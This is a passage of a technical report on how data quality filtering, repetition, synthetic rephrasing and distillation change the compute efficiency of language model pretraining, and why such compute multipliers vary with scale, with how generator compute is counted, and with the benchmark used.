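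The outcome also depends on the number of training tokens per parameter. Models trained on more tokens per parameter could repeat DCLM-Baseline more often before their scores dropped to the level of unrepeated RefinedWeb. Enlarging the model without adding tokens had the opposite effect. When the filtered corpus held fewer unique tokens than a compute-optimal run needs, repeating it too much could give worse results than RefinedWeb. So a strict filter suits a small model trained for a long time on a reasonably large filtered corpus, with strong regularization, much better than it suits a very large model with little filtered text.

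Developers can repeat some documents more than others. In one experiment, Fang and colleagues drew 138 billion training tokens from a 280-billion-token sample of DCLM-Baseline that kept its duplicates. Repeating the best documents up to five times, and worse ones less often, scored 41.2, compared with 40.4 for taking the best documents with as few repeats as possible and 34.1 for random sampling. When they could choose from the full 3.8 trillion tokens, taking one copy of each top document worked best.

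### Mixing good and ordinary text

Newer experiments mix a small amount of good text with a larger amount of ordinary text. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) scored documents with the DCLM classifier and trained models on a mixture of the highest-scoring documents and ordinary text. Using the top 5% gave the lowest loss until about 5 billion training tokens, and then the top 10% did better. By 30 billion tokens, the loss on the kind of text the classifier had learned to recognise was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%.

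In their experiments with other kinds of scarce text, such as German mixed with English, the best number of repeats reached 15 to 20. Fresh text in the rest of the mixture seems to limit overfitting. However, the best number of repeats fell as the model grew. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) likewise found that a model with 520 million parameters did better with eight repeats of scarce mathematical and scientific text than with 16.

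In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on up to 425 billion tokens. They divided web text into bands by quality and fitted a law to the results from models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. In this law, tokens from better bands carry more information, and larger models exhaust repeated text sooner. The law predicted the losses of larger models and unfamiliar mixtures with an average error of 0.15%.

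Liu and colleagues then used the law to search for the best mixture from a source of 500 billion tokens. The predicted best share of training text from the top 5% of the source was 76% for a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and 40% for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. Larger runs therefore need a larger share of ordinary text but also more passes through the best text, about 16 in this case compared with nine for the smaller run. They tested one predicted mixture, for a model with 2.5 billion parameters, and it beat the preset mixtures they compared it with.

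When Liu and colleagues fitted an ordinary scaling law to the smaller models trained on repeated text, it did worse, predicting lower losses for the larger models than they reached. A compute multiplier extrapolated from small runs on a strictly filtered corpus could be too high for the same reason.

### No filter at all

To test the limit of this trend, Mohri and colleagues applied each of the five filters in the first table to 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and trained models on the results for as many epochs as helped. They tuned weight decay and measured loss on three cleaner collections of text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the filters. A model with 15 million parameters continued to do better with most of the filters, however long it trained.

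Keeping 2.1% of such a small sample leaves only about 14 million tokens, which could have put DCLM-Baseline at an unfair disadvantage. The team therefore repeated that comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, and the unfiltered text still gave better results.

Mohri and colleagues also added deliberately bad text. Random strings of letters did little harm to larger models. Extra web documents with shuffled words eventually helped a 330-million-parameter model, perhaps because a shuffled page still shows which words occur together. The researchers suggest that a large enough model can learn from bad text without letting it interfere with what it learns from good text, while a small model lacks the capacity for both.

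Filters are still useful today. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one epoch of the 670-million-token sample before the unfiltered text beat RefinedWeb. With a 10-billion-token sample, it needed about ten epochs, so 15 times as much text required 150 times as much compute. Larger models reach the crossover in fewer epochs. The team extrapolates both trends to the 240-trillion-token crawl and estimates that unfiltered text would beat filtered text at about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs.

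The team reached that estimate in two ways, which give similar compute but very different training runs. One assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, which at 10³⁰ FLOP gives a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for some 40 epochs. The other assumes four epochs, which gives about 170 trillion parameters. The largest sample in the experiments held 10 billion tokens, so the estimate extrapolates to 24,000 times as much text. The evidence for the direction of the trend is much stronger than the evidence for when it would matter.

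### Whether filtering gains compound

Forecasts of AI progress usually multiply the gains of successive years, so that three years of 3× gains become a 27× gain. Vladimir Nesov, among others, objects that many gains do not last long enough to be multiplied this way. A cheaper chip lowers the cost of every later run, but a better data pipeline may help this year's models and do little for larger ones, which need more text than its filters leave. If each gain applies only to the models of its time, multiplying several years of gains exaggerates progress.

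The reply is that, at larger scales, most improvements still beat the methods they replaced. The usual examples are Transformers over LSTMs, Chinchilla proportions and newer activation functions. But these are improvements to models and training, so they are not evidence against the objection about data.

The experiments support the objection for filters with a fixed threshold. The 3% version of BETR was the best choice at 10²⁰ FLOP but worse than the 10% version at 10²². The LAION filter's large lead became a deficit with less than four times as much training.

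The gain from a better way of ranking documents can last longer, because the developer can loosen the threshold as compute grows. BETR's ranking beat that of the earlier DCLM-Baseline filter at all compute budgets from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. It was still 1.7 points ahead on DCLM-RefinedWeb in the run with 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which used about 6×10²² FLOP, several thousand times the smallest budget.

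A better ranking no longer helps once the best choice is to keep all the data. In the fitted formula for Nemotron-CC, the best share to keep reaches 100% at about 4×10²⁵ FLOP, which the largest training runs have already passed. For DCLM-RefinedWeb, it reaches 100% only at about 10³⁰ FLOP. Both figures are long extrapolations, and the Apple team warns that another type of curve may fit better near 100%. The two estimates are too far apart to tell from these data whether filtering still has a large multiplier at the frontier.

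The supply of text may set an earlier limit. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC holds 630 billion tokens, while *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that commercial models typically train on more than 15 trillion. Reaching 15 trillion with the filtered text alone would take about 24 epochs, which is between the ten at which strict filtering did better for language models and the 30 or more at which it did worse for CLIP.

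Gains from different data improvements can also overlap. The DCLM-Baseline classifier has a multiplier of 2.6 on DCLM-RefinedWeb but only 1.9 on Nemotron-CC. A forecaster who multiplied 2.6 by the gain from switching to Nemotron-CC would overstate the combined gain by more than a third. Gains do not always overlap, since BETR has the same multiplier of 4.7 on both pools. Instead of multiplying gains from separate small experiments, a forecaster can compare a complete new recipe with a complete old one at the largest practical scale.

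## Experiments on synthetic data and distillation

A filter can only choose among existing documents. Once a developer has used up the good ones, a language model can supply more by rewriting existing documents or writing new ones. A small model can also learn directly from a larger one. In several controlled experiments, training on synthetic text worked better than training on ordinary web text or repeating the existing data more times. But these methods rely on a second model, and the compute multiplier can shrink or vanish once that model's compute is included.

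### Rephrasing web pages

To rephrase a web page, a developer gives it to a language model with a prompt describing the desired style. The model writes a new version, and the developer uses simple rules to discard failed attempts before adding the rest to the training corpus. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) rephrased web text in two styles, as clear, well-organised prose like Wikipedia's and as a conversation of questions and answers. They also produced synthetic textbooks by giving a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters only an outline derived from web text and having it write the chapters from its own knowledge.

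The team trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They compared each kind of synthetic text, alone and in mixtures, with text from Common Crawl, and measured loss on a varied set of other English texts. The table gives the results for models with 1 billion parameters.

| Training text | Compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No clear improvement |
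| One-third or two-thirds rephrased text | Lower loss |
| Textbooks only | Notably higher loss |
| Two-thirds textbooks | Higher loss |
| One-third textbooks | Higher loss up to about 20 billion tokens, lower loss beyond that |

At larger data budgets, training on the mixture with one-third rephrased text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone. Because the models are the same size, using fewer tokens also means using less training compute.

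This result is hard to express as token effectiveness. If 100 billion tokens of the mixture match 500 billion tokens of web text, the 33 billion rephrased tokens must be worth 433 billion web tokens, or 13 each. At a speed-up of 10 instead of 5, they must be worth 28 each. Yet a corpus of only rephrased text is worth no more than the same amount of web text. No single η describes a rephrased token, because its value depends on the rest of the corpus.

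Kang and colleagues examined whether vocabulary could explain these results. Synthetic text uses a slightly narrower range of words than the web, and words that are common in the tests but rare in training raise the loss. This may be why pure synthetic text does poorly, but it doesn't explain why mixtures do so well, because unmixed web text matched the tests' word frequencies most closely.

The gain also looks large because the baseline was unfiltered web text, and rewriting a page in clean prose has much of the same effect as filtering. Filtering alone can give multipliers of a similar size. For example, benchmark-targeted ranking achieved 4.7 over text that had already passed simple rules, though on different tests. A developer who already filters strictly should expect rephrasing to give less than a factor of 5 to 10.

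The textbook results rule out a fixed multiplier, because a mixture with one-third textbooks has a multiplier below 1 for short runs and above 1 for long ones. But with a fixed 50 billion training tokens, the advantage of this mixture seems to shrink as the model grows. A high share of rephrased text also works less well for larger models. So synthetic text looks better for small models trained for a long time than for large models trained briefly.

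The team fitted a scaling law to each mixture to estimate E, the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data. Nearly all the mixtures with synthetic text had a lower estimated E than web text alone. If those estimates are right, training with synthetic text can reach some losses that training on this web text alone cannot reach at any scale, and the multiplier is undefined at those losses. However, estimates of E are fragile, and these come from models with at most 3 billion parameters.

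The low values of E are also evidence in the debate about *model collapse*, the prediction that models deteriorate when they train on the output of other models. Some theoretical work predicts harm from even a small share of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues saw no such harm from rephrased text, but their results for the textbooks were closer to the prediction. They tested only one round of generation, while the theory is mainly about repeated rounds.

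They recommend about 30% rephrased text. That figure is approximate because their finer search tested nothing between 20% and 50%, and only the main runs tested 33%. They also compared Llama 3 generators of three sizes by training a model with 1 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens. The generator with 8 billion parameters produced better text than the one with 3 billion. The one with 70 billion did no better than the one with 8 billion, and did worse when writing Wikipedia-style prose.

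### Rephrasing compared with repetition

A developer with a fixed corpus has to compare training on a rephrased document with training on the original again. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model from China, describes such a test. The developers split long documents into chunks, had a language model rewrite the chunks in order with the earlier text as context, and joined the rewritten chunks. They checked that each new version kept the meaning of its source. They trained an early checkpoint of K2 on encyclopedic text in three ways and tested the resulting models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

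| Training text | Passes | Accuracy on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different rephrased versions | 1 | 28.94% |

Seventy per cent of the improvement came from the first rewriting, even though the model still read the same words ten times. Nine further versions added only 1.55 points, so variety helped, but apparently less than whatever the first rewriting changed in the text. The developers rephrased each of the other large knowledge collections at most twice. The experiment did not compare rewritten text with fresh text, so it gives no estimate of η, and it measured recall of facts instead of general ability.

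Qin and colleagues ran a broader comparison and reached a less favourable conclusion. They had SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, write up to 16 paraphrases of each document, in forms such as a list of questions or a table. They then trained their own models, with at most 600 million parameters, once on the originals and paraphrases together. They fitted the same formula for η as for repeated text, in which R* is the most that derived text can add, as a multiple of the original corpus. For paraphrases the constants are ln K = 30.50, ρ = −1.52 and σ = −1.30. Both exponents are more than three times as large in magnitude as those for repetition, so R* falls much faster as the model grows or the amount of unique text increases.

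At 20 unique tokens per parameter, the two sets of constants give these ceilings:

| Model size | R* for repetition | R* for paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | 14 | 35 |
| 100 million | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

Paraphrases can make a corpus worth 36 times its size for the smallest models, but at 7 billion parameters they would add only 3%, however many the developer generated. Qin and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing is ineffective at 7 billion parameters or more, or at four times the Chinchilla amount of data, although elsewhere in the paper they require both conditions. The fitted constants support the view that model size alone is enough, since the 3% applies at the ordinary Chinchilla ratio.

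The experiments measured only part of this decline. With 600 million parameters, repetition clearly beat paraphrasing above about eight unique tokens per parameter. The figure for 7 billion parameters is extrapolated from a steep curve to models more than ten times larger than any tested.

The generator makes that extension doubtful. A 30-million-parameter student learned from a model 57 times its size, which had probably learned a great deal that the student could not easily learn from its own corpus. A 7-billion-parameter student would learn from a model a quarter of its size. Because the experiments never varied the generator, they cannot separate the effect of a larger student from the effect of a generator with less to teach it. The comparison of Llama 3 generators gives some reason to think the generator matters, since even a 3-billion-parameter generator was too small for the best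 results there.

Rephrasing still beat repetition for K2, which uses 32 billion parameters for each token and 1 trillion in total. This is evidence that rephrasing doesn't generally fail above 7 billion parameters. The result doesn't refute the fitted law for loss, because the test covered only factual questions about one kind of text.

*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports gains from synthetic text at 8 billion parameters too. It comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in the result. At 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, models trained on its corpus scored 3.1, 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points higher than models trained on Nemotron-Synth, a rival synthetic corpus, so the lead did not disappear with size. But because both corpora are synthetic, these figures don't show whether either would beat repeating the original documents.

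### New documents from a small corpus

A model can rephrase a document, which keeps its content, or write a different document on a related subject, which may teach connections that no single document contains. For example, a research paper and the code that implements it share an idea, but ordinary training treats them as unrelated. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, turned such connections into training text in three steps.

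- They represented every document in the corpus as a list of numbers and found pairs with similar content, leaving out near-copies.
- They took a model already trained on the corpus and trained it further to write the second document of a pair after reading the first.
- They gave this generator documents from the corpus, collected what it wrote, and trained a new model from scratch on the real and synthetic text together.

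The generator has 3 billion parameters, the same as the final model, and learned from the same text. No stronger model supplies knowledge, apart from a small outside model that helped match the documents. The generator used a real review of San Diego coffee houses to write an essay about espresso machines and a piece comparing the city's coffee with New York's.

Yang and colleagues compared three ways to use a budget of 200 billion training tokens. The baseline repeated 10 billion unique real tokens 20 times. The new method used 75 billion synthetic tokens once and repeated the 10 billion real tokens 12.5 times. An "oracle" used 200 billion unique real tokens. They then ran the same comparison with five times the budget.

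| | 200 billion training tokens | 1 trillion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unique real tokens in the baseline | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Baseline accuracy on six question sets | 47.66% | 55.35% |
| Gain from synthetic documents | 2.32 points | 0.84 points |
| Gain from the oracle's extra text | 5.54 points | 1.73 points |
| Share of the oracle's gain | 42% | 48% |

The paper describes this as a large part of the benefit of 20 times as much unique data. In the larger experiment, however, the oracle had 482 billion unique tokens, less than ten times as many as the baseline, and was trained on them about twice. A smaller experiment suggests this makes little difference, since training twice on 200 billion tokens gave almost the same average accuracy as training once on 400 billion. The 48% is still imprecise, because scores on several of the tests had nearly stopped improving. On two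 of the six tests, the model with synthetic documents gained more than the oracle.

The method's data multiplier is roughly 1.7 to 2.5, not the eight that 42% of the gain from 20 times the text might suggest. Repetition already extracts much of the value of a small corpus. The estimate assumes that accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective data. Under the repetition law from Muennighoff and colleagues, the baseline would need about 17 billion unique tokens to match the result with synthetic documents. Under the law that Qin and colleagues fitted for repetition, it would need about 25 billion. This conversion is rough, but it gives a better sense of the gain than the factor of 20 does.

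The synthetic documents became more accurate with scale. An automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of those from the smaller experiment, 8.7% of those from the larger one, and 1.8% of real documents. However, the best share of synthetic text was smaller in the larger experiment, where more real text was available. In the smaller experiment, the best amount was 75 billion synthetic tokens out of 200 billion training tokens. In the larger one, 125 billion out of 1 trillion did better than 250 billion on nearly every test.

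### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a student model can train on text the teacher model has written. It can also train to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token that came next. A large teacher extracts regularities from a huge amount of text, and the student learns them from the teacher instead of from that text. Distilling an ensemble trained on the student's own corpus is different because it adds no outside knowledge.

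Yang and colleagues point out that distillation often works best when the student trains only on synthetic text, whereas their own method needed a mixture. They argue that a strong teacher supplies knowledge in a compressed, cleaner form, so the student learns quickly but soon approaches the teacher's level and improves little after that.

A curve that rises quickly and then flattens does not fit the usual picture of effective compute, in which a better recipe also produces new capabilities with the same compute. Ho of Epoch AI explains that distillation does not produce such capabilities. If the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, training a student with the same amount would not make it more capable than the best existing model. The multiplier is therefore large for modest targets, falls as the target approaches the teacher's level, and does not help predict the next frontier model.

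DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of its training compute, but the gain from distillation depends heavily on how many students share the teacher. If the teacher's compute is 1 and n students share it equally, each student takes 0.03 + 1/n. The multiplier, which is 1 divided by that total, is 0.97 for one student, 7.7 for ten and 25 for a hundred, and it cannot exceed about 33. These figures are somewhat too high because they use the compute for BERT's full performance as the baseline, and training an ordinary model to 97% of that performance would have taken less.

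### Charging for the generator

For synthetic text, it is possible to estimate how much the generator's compute reduces the multiplier. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third as many as training it. A generator with G parameters that reads a document and writes a version of equal length therefore uses about 4G operations per synthetic token. A student with N parameters uses 6N operations for every token it trains on. If synthetic text makes up a share s of those tokens, and the student reads it once, generation increases the student's compute by a fraction of

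(2/3) × s × G/N

A hypothetical student model with 1 billion parameters trains on 60 billion tokens of web text and 30 billion rephrased tokens, which takes 5.4×10²⁰ FLOP. If the old recipe needed five times as many tokens, all from the web, to reach the same loss, it would take 2.7×10²¹ FLOP, so the usual compute multiplier is 5.

The generator has 8 billion parameters. Reading and rewriting 30 billion tokens takes 9.6×10²⁰ FLOP, which is more than the student's own training took. Training the generator on 2 trillion tokens took another 9.6×10²² FLOP. The multiplier depends on how much of the generator's compute is counted in the student's total.

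| Compute included | Students sharing the extra cost | FLOP per student | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training | Not applicable | 5.4×10²⁰ | 5.0 |
| Student's training and generation | 1 | 1.5×10²¹ | 1.8 |
| Student's training and generation | 10 | 6.4×10²⁰ | 4.2 |
| All of that and the generator's training | 1 | 9.8×10²² | 0.03 |
| All of that and the generator's training | 45 | 2.7×10²¹ | 1.0 |
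| All of that and the generator's training | 1,000 | 6.4×10²⁰ | 4.2 |

The compute multiplier for the same rephrased text ranges from 5 down to 0.03 depending on which compute is counted, even though the student model and its loss stay the same. If the count includes training the generator, the text has to be used to train 45 students before it saves any compute.

Kang and colleagues used a generator with 7 billion parameters. By the same formula, if all the compute for generation were counted against one student with 1 billion parameters, trained on one-third rephrased text, the multiplier would fall from 5–10 to about 2–4. In practice they reused the text for hundreds of models, so generation added little compute per model.

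Qin and colleagues left generation out of their compute figures because it can be done separately from training. By the formula, producing each paraphrased token takes 23 times as much compute as training a 50-million-parameter student on it, and about twice as much as training a 600-million-parameter student on it. Paraphrasing beat repetition most clearly for the smaller models, where the uncounted compute is greatest relative to training.

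When a student is much larger than its generator, generating the data takes negligible compute compared with training. If the hypothetical student had 100 billion parameters and the same generator, generation would add less than 2% to its training compute. But the best evidence for a large multiplier comes from students smaller than their generators, so there is no good reason to assume that the multiplier would still be 5.

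The comparison for synthetic bootstrapped pretraining leaves out a different kind of compute. Yang and colleagues call it compute-matched, meaning that the final runs process equal numbers of tokens, but the generator starts as a fully trained baseline model. In the smaller experiment, training that model and the final one took 3.6×10²¹ FLOP each, and generating the synthetic text took at least another 4.5×10²⁰. The whole procedure therefore needs more than twice the baseline's compute, even before counting the compute for matching documents and tuning the generator.

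A fairer comparison is with a larger model, which the team trained with 6 billion parameters on the same repeated text, using twice the baseline's compute. Its average accuracy rose by 2.69 points, slightly more than the 2.32 points from synthetic documents, although the synthetic documents did better on two of the three measures of loss. A developer starting from scratch would gain about as much from doubling the model size as from generating synthetic documents. A developer who already has the baseline model, or who wants a small final model that takes little compute to run, has more reason to generate the documents.

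Which compute to include depends on what the multiplier is for. A developer deciding whether to use an existing open-weight generator should ignore the compute that trained it, because that compute has already been used, but a forecaster estimating how much compute the world needs to reach a new capability has to include it. Ho notes that counts of training compute usually include only the smaller model, so part of the larger model's compute later appears as progress in methods. Adding up effective compute across the industry would then count the same operations twice, once as the large model's training and again as the small model's efficiency.

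Regulators who set thresholds in FLOP face the same choice. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Recital 111 counts activities meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Under that wording, the invented student's total would rise from 5.4×10²⁰ to 1.5×10²¹ FLOP. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the generator, which in this example is 64 times as large as everything else combined.

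## Comparisons of which abilities improve with better data and with more compute

Even when everyone agrees on which compute to count, a compute multiplier depends on the test. If better data were equivalent to three times the compute, a model trained on it would perform as well on every test as a model trained on the old data with three times the compute. If it instead matches a much larger run on science questions and a smaller one on everyday reasoning, the multiplier differs by test, and any single figure for effective compute depends on which tests are included.

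### Loss-to-loss curves

One way to compare patterns of ability is to plot a model's loss on one text against its loss on another. As a model grows or trains for longer, both losses fall, and the points trace a *loss-to-loss curve*. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that these curves follow a simple formula:

L_y = E_y + K·(L_x − E_x)^κ

L_x and L_y are the model's losses on the two texts. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that training on the given corpus could reach on them, and K and κ are fitted constants. When κ is above 1, further improvement on the first text brings less and less improvement on the second.

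The team trained 528 models, 88 on each of six corpora, which ranged from ordinary web text to pure code. As models trained on English web text improved on that text, their loss on code fell by less and less. The fitted curves for code loss levelled off well above the loss that models trained on code reached. Even with unlimited English text, extra compute may therefore never match the gain on code from adding code to the corpus, which would mean that gain has no finite compute multiplier.

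The effect of the corpus also varied between benchmarks. With 10²¹ FLOP per model, the losses from the other five corpora differed from those from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, by an average of 9% on HellaSwag and 25% on ARC-Easy.

### What moves a model to a different curve

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one architecture and one training recipe. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) also varied the recipe to find out what determines the curve. They trained models with up to 420 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, C4 or The Pile, a mixture of books, papers, code and web pages. Some were Llama models, which are Transformers, and others were Mamba models, which compress earlier text into a running summary instead of looking back at every token. With public models of up to 20 billion parameters included, they had more than 6,000 checkpoints,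 which are copies of a model saved during training.

The researchers changed one part of the training recipe at a time, retrained the model and checked whether its checkpoints still fell on the old curve. The table gives the area between the old and new curves, with losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte.

| What changed | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Training data | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
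| Tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | 0.01 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Context length | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | 0.02 |

This matters for effective compute because if a gain had the same multiplier on both tests, the new model would have the same two losses as a larger run on the old data, and its point would stay on the old curve. If the point moves to another curve, the two multipliers differ. Unlike a change of data, a better architecture resembles extra compute by this test.

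Part of the shift is expected, since a model trained on FineWeb-Edu will have a low loss on FineWeb-Edu. Benchmark losses are more informative. The table shows the loss on correct answers for Llama models trained on about 8 billion tokens. PIQA tests practical knowledge of everyday objects, and ARC-Challenge is a harder version of ARC-Easy.

| Test | FineWeb-Edu, 365 million parameters | FineWeb-Edu, 417 million | C4, 365 million | C4, 417 million |
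|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 3.10 | 3.02 | 3.05 | 2.95 |
| PIQA | 4.04 | 3.96 | 3.90 | 3.76 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.78 | 5.73 | 6.33 | 6.25 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.39 | 5.26 | 5.77 | 5.63 |

Enlarging the model improved results on all four tests with either corpus. Switching from C4 to FineWeb-Edu improved results on the two ARC tests, which consist of science questions, and worsened them on the other two. The smaller FineWeb-Edu model beat the larger C4 model on both ARC tests, but the smaller C4 model beat the larger FineWeb-Edu model on PIQA. FineWeb-Edu's compute multiplier over C4 is therefore above 1 on ARC and below 1 on PIQA.

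The finding about architecture holds better on average than on individual tests. When trained on FineWeb-Edu, the larger Mamba model had a loss of 5.27 on ARC-Easy, compared with 5.73 for Llama. That gap is almost as large as the difference that changing the corpus made for Llama. With C4, the gap between Mamba and Llama nearly disappeared.

How a model is built and trained can also shift the curve. Some public models with 1.7 billion parameters did not fit the curves for their corpora, possibly because they use the same table of numbers to read tokens and to predict them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite work in which growing a model gradually from a smaller one changed how its loss translated into accuracy. They varied weight decay only between 0.033 and 0.1, so their results do not cover the much stronger settings that help with repeated text.

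### Duplicates in The Pile

Public models with up to 12 billion parameters show a similar split. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) compares two versions of the Pythia model family, one trained on the full text of The Pile and the other on a copy without duplicates. At 6.9 billion parameters, removing the duplicates raised the loss on The Pile's test text from 1.626 to 1.644, but also raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 54.0% to 54.5%. Interpolating between model sizes gives the copy without duplicates a compute multiplier of about 0.85 for test loss and 1.1 for benchmark accuracy.

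The two measures probably disagree because The Pile's test text resembles the version with duplicates. A developer who judged the cleanup only by loss on that text would reject it.

### A tenfold gain on HellaSwag

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) is a forum post about where efficiency gains come from. In the discussion of the post, one participant gives an example of a roughly tenfold gain in compute efficiency without distillation or synthetic data. The participant compares three model families, each trained at several sizes, and claims that DeepMind's Gopher (2021) reaches the same HellaSwag scores as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia (both 2023) with roughly a tenth of the compute.

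Even if the figure is right, it does not isolate the effect of data. Gopher's corpus contained about 2.1 terabytes of books, roughly 20 times the amount in The Pile, on which the other two families trained. It also contained far more news. But DeepMind may also have tuned its training better.

The figure is also hard to check, because *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the Gopher paper, gives HellaSwag scores by model size only as a plot. The scoring method alone could create a gap this large. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible ending to a passage. One scoring method picks the ending with the highest total probability, which favours short endings, and another adjusts for length. The largest Cerebras-GPT model, with 13 billion parameters, scores 51.3% with the first method and 68.4% with the second.

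The Cerebras-GPT family reaches 51.3% at about 1.7×10²¹ FLOP with the length adjustment and at 2.3×10²² FLOP without it. This 14-fold difference comes entirely from the method, so comparing an adjusted result with an unadjusted one would misstate efficiency by that factor.

LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, allows a more direct comparison because both papers report scores by model size. The Gopher family's 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 62.1%, and its 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 68.5%. If each was trained on 300 billion tokens, interpolation gives them multipliers between 1.2 and 1.7 over Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. These multipliers could be somewhat low, because LAMBADA exists in two formats and the Gopher team removed training documents that resembled the test. Even so, the scores don't suggest a general tenfold advantage.

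Gopher's strengths also differ from those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The largest Gopher model used about 1.6 times as much training compute.

| Test | Gopher | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 60.0% | 43.9% |
| Natural Questions accuracy, with 64 examples in the prompt | 28.2% | 29.9% |
| Loss on Project Gutenberg books (bits per byte) | 0.656 | 1.16 |
| Loss on OpenWebText2 web pages (bits per byte) | 0.677 | 0.624 |

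Gopher did worse than GPT-3 on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, despite using more compute, so its multiplier over GPT-3 on that test is below about 0.6. The Gopher team suspected that the training data was the cause, since GPT-3 had seen 50% more examples from Wikipedia. Gopher's large lead on books fits that explanation.

Extra compute doesn't improve every ability equally either. Going from 7.1 billion to 280 billion parameters raised the Gopher family's MMLU average from 29.5% to 60.0%, but its high-school mathematics score only from 23.0% to 23.7%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. A corpus that lifted the smaller model clearly above chance in that subject would have been equivalent to more than 40 times the compute there, but perhaps to very little extra compute elsewhere.

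### Averaging two multipliers

Suppose a developer adds a large collection of science textbooks to its corpus and trains a model with 10²¹ FLOP. On a science test, the new model matches a model trained on the old corpus with 8×10²¹ FLOP, so the multiplier is 8. On a test of everyday reasoning, it matches one trained on the old corpus with 9×10²⁰ FLOP, so the multiplier is 0.9.

The average depends on the weight of each test and on the type of mean. A geometric mean suits multipliers better than an arithmetic mean because it treats a doubling and a halving as equal and opposite changes.

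| Weight on the science test | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 75% | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| 90% | 6.4 | 7.3 |

All of these figures describe the same model. With equal weights, its effective compute is 2.7×10²¹ FLOP, but a model trained on the old data with that much compute would be worse at science and better at everyday reasoning than this one.

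Averaging the scores first introduces unintended weights. Suppose every doubling of compute adds 4 points on the science test and 12 on the reasoning test. The new corpus then raises the science score by 12 points and lowers the reasoning score by almost 2, for an average gain of about 5. Since a doubling of compute raises the average by 8 points, the multiplier is about 1.6. This gives the science test a weight of 25%, because each test counts in proportion to how steeply its score rises with compute.

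Real averages can also rise while scores on some tests fall. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports the effect of a stricter quality filter on the data for fine-tuning, a later stage of training on example conversations. The filter cut the examples from 1.83 million to 1.15 million. Accuracy fell from 77.6% to 75.4% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but rose from 65.1% to 68.6% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The mean over six tests rose from 68.0 to 68.8. A user who gave MATH-500 about 40% of the weight and split the rest equally among the other five tests would see no gain.

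Two methods can also rank differently on loss than on benchmarks. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) compares two ways of using a small high-quality collection to select web text. Resampling the web to match the collection gave lower loss on similar text, but filtering with a quality classifier gave better results on downstream tasks.

### The case for a single number

The main argument for a single index is that models good at one thing are usually good at others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) looked for *principal components*, weighted combinations of benchmark scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. One component explained about 80% of the variation across 77 models, and three together explained 96.7%, according to a summary in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*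 (2026).

Within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The 2024 paper therefore converts a combination of components into the compute that a model in a reference family, Llama 2 by default, would need for the same result. This measure is effective compute, though the paper uses a different term for it. It predicted performance on complex tasks better than actual compute or parameter counts did.

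However, the 80% figure makes models seem closer to the main line than they are, because variation is a squared quantity. The spread of models away from the line is still half as large as the spread along it. The sample also includes models of very different sizes, which strengthens the correlation between abilities. Testing whether a data gain resembles extra compute requires comparing models with similar compute and different data, and a strong correlation across all sizes provides little evidence about how those models differ.

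*Sloth* (2024) describes a more flexible version that fits each component separately to the logarithm of compute. Model families can differ in starting level alone or in both starting level and slope. Either way, a family can have a different multiplier for each component.

A second defence is that good general-purpose data often helps broadly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite research on models that match images with text, in which more diverse data was the only change that substantially improved performance on unfamiliar kinds of images. Benchmark-targeted ranking also produced generalist models when it targeted a diverse set of tests, but specialist ones when it targeted a single test. A single number is a reasonable summary of a broad improvement when it is based on a broad set of tests with published weights, but a poor summary of what a corpus rich in one subject improves.

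### Frontier models

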